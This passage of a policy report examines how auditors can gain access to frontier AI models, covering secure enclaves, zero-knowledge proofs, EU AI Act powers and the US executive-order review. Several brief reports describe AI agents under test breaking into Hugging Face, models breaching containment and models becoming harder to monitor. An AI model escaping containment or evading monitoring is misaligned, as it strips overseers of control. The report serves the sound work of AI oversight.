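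These limits matter more for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, because scores from a chosen probe rarely show anything unexpected. An open-ended search is better done in a room at the developer's office, where the auditor can browse raw activations without taking them out. Tlaie and Farrell also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results. It works well for hiding whether one person's data was in a dataset, but developers mostly want to hide facts about the whole model, such as its design.

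### When results might be false

Auditors worry that the audited company, which runs the interface, could substitute a safer model, edit the scores or return activations from a harmless prompt. In the experiment with falsified answers, access to hidden layers exposed such swaps only some of the time.

A spot check would catch crude cheating. The company delivers all 10,000 scores, and the auditor then picks 100 prompts at random and watches staff rerun them at the office. If 5% of the scores were false, the auditor would have about a 0.6% chance of missing them all (0.95¹⁰⁰). But if the company had falsified only ten scores, that chance would be about 90%. The company could also defeat the check altogether by running a fake model in front of the auditor.

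A stronger reply is to use hardware that can show which software it is running. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer. Its chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a distant user checks an enclave, a procedure called remote attestation:

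1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that vouches for the key.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the software changes.
3. The chip signs a report that contains all the hashes and a number supplied by the user, which proves that the report is fresh.
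4. The user compares the hashes with those of software that they or someone they trust has inspected.
5. If everything matches, the user sends in their data through an encrypted channel.

In an audit, both sides do this before the developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the test. The enclave runs only code that both have approved. Either side can hide parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

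*Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out a protocol in which the enclave also signs the result, in a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Customers can later check that the model they are using is the one that received the score. The protocol allows the developer to test a compressed version of the model, with weights rounded to fewer digits, but someone then has to show that it behaves like the full model.

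### What the enclave pilots tested

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). The participants used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of confidential material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

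In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI, the audit research institute, ran unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

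The developer also gained from this secrecy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has met the test questions in training to a student who has peeked at the exam. If Google can't see the questions, customers have more reason to believe the score. But the evaluators judged only the model's outputs and couldn't see its activations. Both sides could in principle approve code that reads activations inside an enclave, but this pilot didn't test that.

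Google's multiple roles in the pilot weaken the guarantee. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. Google built the model, owned the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report. The Gemini software also contained proprietary parts that the evaluators couldn't fully inspect, which AVERI knew and accepted. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for the organisations that took part, disclose these gaps and plan to work on them. Isaac and colleagues still write that they "can cryptographically verify" that each side's material stays private, which overstates what the pilot established.

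The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that enclaves are not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine, which an audited company has if it hosts the enclave. Moving the enclave to a neutral data centre would reassure the auditor but put the developer's weights on someone else's machines.

The developer also risks faults in the software around the enclave. WhatsApp processes some private messages with AMD and Nvidia enclave technology. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed that system and found 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Developers therefore have good reason to commission such a review before putting frontier weights into an enclave.

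Computing power seems to cost less than people's time. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown below 5%, but they cite Nvidia for that figure and report no measurement of their own. They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. Larger models will cost more because they need more chips. The Gemini pilot used one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model would need at least 13, even at one byte per weight. The timing of messages between chips can also leak information.

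Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such methods needed significant efficiency gains before they could work for frontier systems. The Gemini pilot moved from a toy to a commercial product, but success with a model that fits on one chip is weak evidence that the methods would work for the largest ones. Access during training would be harder still. Enclaves for training require bigger changes to a company's infrastructure and make it harder for engineers to find faults, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper.

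Governments are supporting further work. NIST, the US standards agency, is collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, describes a joint research programme between a ministry, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The programme includes work on protecting model weights.

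### Proving that a test took place

A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor verify a test result without trusting the developer's hardware. It proves mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer then runs the agreed test and produces a proof that the reported score follows from those weights. The auditor can check this proof without seeing the weights.

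When the developer runs the auditor's test and reports only the score, the auditor doesn't learn the reason for the score. This arrangement protects trade secrets best, because the developer discloses only what can be inferred from the score. It doesn't keep the auditor's questions secret, since the developer has to see them to run the test.

Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. Tlaie and Farrell say it is not yet known whether these proofs can work for the largest language models. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but they consider it far from ready for modern language models. For now, neither method is a practical way to audit a frontier model.

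Even a proof that took little compute would not show whether customers get the model that the developer committed to. Brundage and colleagues suggest fingerprinting, a method meant to detect significant changes to the weights from a model's answers to ordinary queries, though they caution that its limits need more study. If fingerprinting became reliable, an auditor could use the proof to confirm that a score came from a particular set of weights, and regular fingerprint checks to confirm that the product on sale uses those weights.

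## The European Union's power to demand access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that doesn't provide it. It can therefore override a developer's refusal to set up an enclave or let an auditor into its office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

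Until then, the Commission depended on companies to offer access. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to Claude Mythos Preview after four or five meetings about the model.

The EU's powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that the Commission enforces through its AI Office. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is a "provider" under the Act and must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل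 اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### From a question to a fine

The Commission normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that the Act already requires the provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request, according to the European Commission's page *Article 91*.

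The next step is an evaluation of the model under Article 92. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check whether a provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk to the EU, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel, a body of 60 outside experts. For a systemic risk, the Act doesn't require the AI Office to ask for documents first, so in an emergency it could evaluate the model without doing so.

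Under Article 93, the Commission can then require corrective measures. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays reporting by Politico, explains that the Commission can ask for extra safeguards if it has a serious and substantiated suspicion of systemic risk. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A provider can be fined for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation, even if its model is harmless. Some companies might pay the fine rather than show anyone their weights, so the possible loss of the EU market is probably the stronger threat.

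The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

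### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 itself mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The implementing regulation goes much further. A decision requesting access may cover:

- use of the model through an API, and internal access at the company;
- source code and weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is interacting with it.

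The last item seems to include reading activations and steering. The regulation doesn't mention checkpoints, gradients or fine-tuning, but the list is open-ended, and the Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's own evaluators, and the Commission can now require that for its own evaluations.

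The Commission can demand only access that is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. If it only wanted to know whether a model treats two groups differently on average, it would struggle to justify a demand for weights, since Goyal and colleagues found that internals barely improve such audits. It would have a better case if it wanted to fine-tune a model suspected of having hidden dangerous abilities. The decision can also set a minimum response speed, so that a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

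The phrase "access to model weights" does not settle whether the Commission may take a copy. A decision could instead let evaluators work with the weights on the company's machines. The regulation requires the Commission to assess the security arrangements of the experts it appoints but sets no comparable test for the Commission's own computers, which come under the Act's general confidentiality rules. Before the powers took effect, journalists asked how the Commission would secure a model it had access to, but its spokesman gave The Decoder and other outlets no specifics. Developers have reason to want those details before any frontier model's weights are transferred to the Commission.

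The Commission may also order a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. This keeps the company from seeing the test questions, but Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs as one of the controls against theft of the model. Without any logs, the company might never find out that an evaluator, or a hacker using an evaluator's account, had taken the weights. Under the "necessary" limit, the two sides could still agree to record how much data leaves the system without recording the questions.

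### Who evaluates, and who learns the secrets

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through an ordinary procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

The Act requires these experts to be independent of every AI provider. When assessing independence, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider during at least the previous 12 months. It also considers whether it has appointed the expert as an evaluator before. Experts must declare their interests.

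None of these connections automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission could appoint someone who had worked for a rival developer six months earlier if it still considered that person independent. The Commission probably needs some of this freedom because experts are scarce. But the provider would have little say. It can object in writing, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

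Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. They also have the duty of professional secrecy that the EU treaties impose on officials. The regulation doesn't restrict where they may work afterwards, but it is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical advisers of a provider the Commission is considering fining. These advisers may read other companies' unredacted documents in the case file. An adviser who joins the provider or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. An expert who has studied a model's weights has probably learned more that a rival could use, but has no equivalent obligation.

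The accused provider sees only redacted versions of other companies' documents. A company may have to justify its redactions document by document, and if it doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a week to object. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, either immediately or after a delay.

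### What the code of practice adds

Many developers have already promised some access, without a Commission decision, by signing the EU's code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign the code.

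Signatories to the code agree to have independent outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless it is about as safe as a model that has already been through this process or they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The people testing the model should get its activations, gradients and logits where these suit the risk and the method. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

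As written, the code can give an evaluator nearly as deep a view of the model as an Article 92 decision can, though it has no equivalent of the demand for source code. The main difference is that under the code, the developer picks the evaluator and makes the first judgment about what access is appropriate.

The AI Office is trying to reduce the developer's influence over the choice of evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a draft in July 2026. Scores would make it harder for a developer to present a friendly consultant as an independent evaluator. They could also direct most of the work to a few established organisations,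 especially if experience with frontier models counts heavily, because evaluators can gain that experience only after a developer has given them access.

### Requests since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office.

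Mondaq divides the requests into two sets. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab48 instead describes replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request doesn't mean a company has done anything wrong.

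According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic a further round of questions about all instances in which their models had breached containment. It asked whether these had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

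These are sensible questions, but the companies themselves answer them. No decision under Article 92, the strongest access power in AI regulation, seems to have become public by early December 2026. In November, a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The Commission could have opened an evaluation without announcing it, but so far only correspondence is on the public record.

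Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the AI Office has few staff for this work. Its safety unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), though other reports put the number at 37 or about 40. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

### Models that are not on the market

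OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and it is unclear how far the Act applies at that stage. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that calls the breach a murky case for enforcement for this reason. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and an escape from a test hardly fits that description.

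Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that the rules cover a model's life cycle. The law gives some support for this view, since a duty to assess systemic risks would make little sense if a provider could wait until after release to start. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market during an emergency also suggests that it can act before launch. But that power comes from the implementing regulation, which can't extend the scope of the Act.

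Separating questions from inspections resolves part of the disagreement. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in the EU, so they are providers, and the Commission can reasonably ask how they test and contain the models they build. Its November questions about containment, at least as the Commission described them, were not limited to released models. It would have a weaker case for demanding the weights of a model that a company had never released and used only for its own research. If the exemption covers such models, the EU could not demand access in time for some of the most important audits, including the search for a hidden objective before a company relies on a model internally.

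Hungary wants the EU to be involved much earlier. In October 2026, it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. Hungary's technology minister explains in 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) that the team could join in while a company is developing and testing a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work. caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that the evaluators would have security clearance in advance and that a network of national contact points would respond if a developer lost control of a model. According to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, frontier laboratories would have to accept independent evaluators.

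The minister, Zoltán Tanács, argues that voluntary commitments by developers are not enough. The Commission can already demand employee-level access for a particular evaluation, but a permanent team with the power to halt training would go well beyond Article 92, so the EU would probably need a new law. It would also need the cooperation of the United States, which is home to several of the leading laboratories and whose government opposes international AI regulation. A team that moved between rival laboratories would learn all their methods, so rules on its members' later employment would matter more than they do for a one-off evaluation.

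The AI Office is currently gathering advice on less coercive forms of access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces an online workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who have employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents for an extended period. It lists questions about how long they should stay, when a provider may redact or delay their reports, and whether they need cooling-off periods and rotation.

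### Judging firms by their own definitions

Martino Lena (2026) raises an objection that more access would not answer. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* argues that the AI Office enforces the Act using definitions it has little control over. Providers partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these as decisions, so the AI Office may see a test result without learning why the provider considered it good enough.

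Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 45%. An evaluator with the weights can rerun the test to confirm that figure, and may find that better prompting raises it to 60%. But access to the weights won't show whether the threshold should have been 50% or 20%. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling providers how to make them. This would at least allow comparisons between companies, although a developer could disclose a lax threshold and keep it.

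The criticism is weaker when the AI Office investigates a systemic risk under Article 92, because the office can then choose its own tests and judge the danger itself, whatever threshold the provider set. But as long as the office relies on information requests, it depends heavily on the companies' own accounts. The open letter from November contains a similar complaint about self-declarations and a call for the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for instance about how much computing power they use.

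### Whether the powers treat providers alike

The law applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes. This includes American companies such as OpenAI and Google, and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A developer that publishes a model's weights can be exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

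Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which helps established developers more than newcomers. The fines can also fall more heavily on small companies. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover, although the Commission has to take the gravity of the breach into account.

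A demand for access also burdens some developers more than others. A company that sells access to a closed model may be showing outsiders its most valuable property, but a developer loses nothing when an evaluator studies weights it has already published.

The largest potential inequality comes from the Commission's discretion. The Act sets no timetable for evaluating every frontier model, and the AI Office could not evaluate them all with its present staff, so it has to choose among them. The November requests went to two companies whose incidents had made headlines, and a company that had kept a similar incident quiet might have received no questions. Politics could also influence the choice. Soares reports that Donald Trump warned the EU it would pay "a very big price" after it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law.

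Before the powers took effect, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the AI Office was expected to begin with safety and security problems common to all providers. That would be fairer than picking one company. The AI Office could treat evaluations the same way by running the same test, with the same depth of access, on all the leading models at about the same time. The first company to open its weights would then at least know that its competitors had to do so too.

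## The United States' voluntary window before release

The United States has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to demand access. Federal agencies see a frontier model before its release only if the developer agrees, and at first they relied on agreements with individual companies. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a wider program of early access. His officials finished the program's rules by August but did not publish them.

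### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Department of Commerce, tests models under individual agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers and had completed over 40 evaluations.

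Developers gave CAISI some models with reduced safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which presumably helps when the correct answers to test questions are classified. The figure of 40 evaluations is a poor measure of the depth of access, because a few days of queries and several months of fine-tuning would each count as one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

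CAISI has since lost two directors. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes one who lost the job within days of getting it in April and a successor who resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now filling in. The center has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, the whole budget would pay for at most ten audits lasting several months each.

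CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that within days of Trump's June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more money. Both could be right, and without published reports, outsiders would have trouble noticing if findings changed.

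### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding ways to hack software. Section 3 set up the access program and gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design it.

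Section 3(a) requires these agencies to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. They must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning how its model scored. NIST's director has only a consulting role in designing the program, and the order does not mention CAISI, the federal body that has completed 40 evaluations.

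The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that had a hidden objective, would fall outside the program if it were mediocre at hacking. This focus also reduces the access the government needs, because testers can measure hacking ability mostly with queries and fine-tuning. They need activations less than an auditor looking for deception does.

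The NSA is an odd choice of evaluator, because it spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models. Like a trusted partner, the NSA might want to use a powerful hacking model itself. It may test the model very thoroughly, but it could have reasons to keep quiet about what it finds.

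The voluntary framework in Section 3(b) has three parts. The first lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. This could be useful if it happens early enough, but a developer can't plan around a threshold it doesn't know. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will want to review the model.

A published limit on training computation would give developers that certainty. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a draft American bill uses 10²⁶. De Mooy notes that developers can stay just below such a limit, that more efficient methods make it obsolete, and that further training that uses little computation can give a model new abilities without crossing it. Testing a model's hacking ability directly avoids these problems but can only be done once the model exists. She would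 use both, with a public limit as a first screen, followed by classified tests.

The second part gives the government access for "up to 30 days" before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Public release comes after that, though news reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release. If a developer wanted a group of banks to have its new model on 31 March, the government could start testing on 1 March. The public would wait until the banks had finished, and the order sets no time limit for that.

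The order allows up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the cut on the grounds that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days for all but the deepest evaluations. Any 30 consecutive days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the full period just meets that standard, but testers who received only half of it would fall well short.

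The order does not define "access", so either an API connection or a copy of the weights would satisfy its wording. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Such questions would add some outside-the-box access. By contrast, the EU regulation lists the main kinds of access the Commission may demand, so providers there know roughly what to expect.

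The same clause makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, safeguards against dishonest insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. A developer worried that the NSA might keep using its model after the review would need a separate agreement or another law to enforce those limits, because section 5 states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The Congressional Research Service adds that gathering sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems would make those systems attractive to attackers.

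Under the third part, developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better cyber tools, but it sets no criteria for choosing partners. A small utility may need the help most, but a large software company is more likely to have the contacts to get it. A company that isn't selected would fix its software later than competitors that are.

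Finally, under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause only prevents officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days after Trump signed the order.

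### How voluntary it was in June

On 12 June, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) states that the bureau had never used its export-control authority to control access to a model. Access to Mythos 5 later resumed, at first only for trusted partners whose names remained secret. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

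On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

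The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events turned a voluntary program into licensing, and calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). This overstates the legal case, since the bureau relied on a different authority, but it is hard to dispute as a description of the companies' position. A developer deciding whether to accept a government "request" now knows that officials can shut down its best product within two hours. The LessWrong post predicted this when Trump signed the order, calling the scheme mandatory in all but name.

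De Mooy's less dramatic explanation of the same behaviour is that laboratories probably calculate that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Companies may also benefit from taking part, because they could tell customers that their model had completed a government security review, which would sound impressive even if the review had been brief.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House then invited industry partners to a meeting about the framework, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

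Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and relays a Politico report that the framework would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. Protect Democracy cites an Axios report that the framework excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights. If so, the framework has a large gap, because a developer can't withdraw an open model if someone finds a danger after release.

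On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued four parts of the government under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. It wants the text, the legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It mainly argues that the public needs the records urgently because new models are already under review, and legislators and investors are about to make decisions that depend on the rules. It adds that the order classifies only the benchmark, and that the rest appears to be unclassified because officials have reportedly disclosed it to private companies. It asked the court to order the records released by the end of September.

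The White House did not publish the framework by that date. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House seems not to have released it since.

### Room for favours and punishment

A secret process lets officials treat companies differently without having to explain why. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. In one, the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. In the other, the president holds back one company's model but approves one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for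 AI model release* (2026) adds that this administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

When the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over its attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". That dispute may have motivated the controls, but Mythos also posed a real hacking risk. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

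OpenAI's treatment is mixed evidence on whether officials played favourites. They delayed its model even though the company had signed a contract with the Defense Department for classified work, which counts against simple favouritism. Yet OpenAI could launch to a limited group and had broad approval within two weeks, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. Different levels of danger might justify the difference, as might one model already being on the market, but nobody outside the process can tell. An honest official would also have trouble refuting an accusation of favouritism, because the evidence that could clear them is secret.

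Secrecy can favour large companies even if every official is scrupulous. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the rules are large and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can schedule its training, testing and launch around them. A newcomer might not learn that its model qualifies until after it has promised customers a release date. De Mooy sees a similar problem in the choice of trusted partners. In early August, about 100 organisations had access through the government's process, under unpublished criteria. She doubts that small firms, researchers and civil-society groups will ever have the standing to negotiate a place.

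### The case for the administration's approach

Trump's order presents the program as a way for the government to work with industry on security without "overly burdensome regulation". A mandatory license would slow every launch and could take years to get through Congress, while a voluntary program could start within 60 days. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software and AI companies, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach". Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety worries to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His warning is reasonable, but rules that only the large companies have read could also keep competitors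 out.

The defence of secrecy comes mostly from outside the government. A columnist at Semafor argues that the review's real purpose is to give the United States a head start on what is coming. Advance knowledge of a model's hacking abilities helps with both attack and defence, so a government would naturally keep it private. He also doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe yet, in which case the public is missing less than it might think by not seeing the results. But he admits that secret tests would not inspire much confidence in a new drug or a car.

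This is a good argument for hiding the test questions and detailed results. It doesn't justify hiding the length of a review, the possible outcomes or the way the government chooses partners, none of which would help a hacker. De Mooy, who accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, points to export controls on encryption. For decades, the government published the key length at which the controls applied, so companies could tell whether their products were covered, but it kept its methods of assessing products classified.

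She proposes a maximum length for the review, after which the developer would be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. She also proposes a right of appeal for developers and yearly public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

In Cen and Alur's terms, her deadline creates a presumption that a model may be released, and the government has to produce evidence to overturn it. A developer could then benefit from stalling, for example by supplying a slow connection and answering questions late until the thirtieth day. Starting the clock only when testers have working access to the final model would remove much of the incentive to stall.

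### Access under audit laws

Unlike the federal window, an audit law could provide a check by someone outside the government and cover more than cyberattacks. Illinois's SB 315, California's 2026 auditing laws and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) all address auditing. But requiring an audit does not by itself entitle the auditor to see a model's internals. That access depends on what the law requires the auditor to conclude and the developer to hand over.

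If the law requires only that a developer follow its own published safety policy, the developer could pass an audit without revealing any of its model's activations. If the law requires only "reasonable" cooperation, the developer and the auditor have to negotiate the level of access in their contract. A legislature that wants white-box audits therefore has to write that access into the law, as the Commission did in its implementing regulation.

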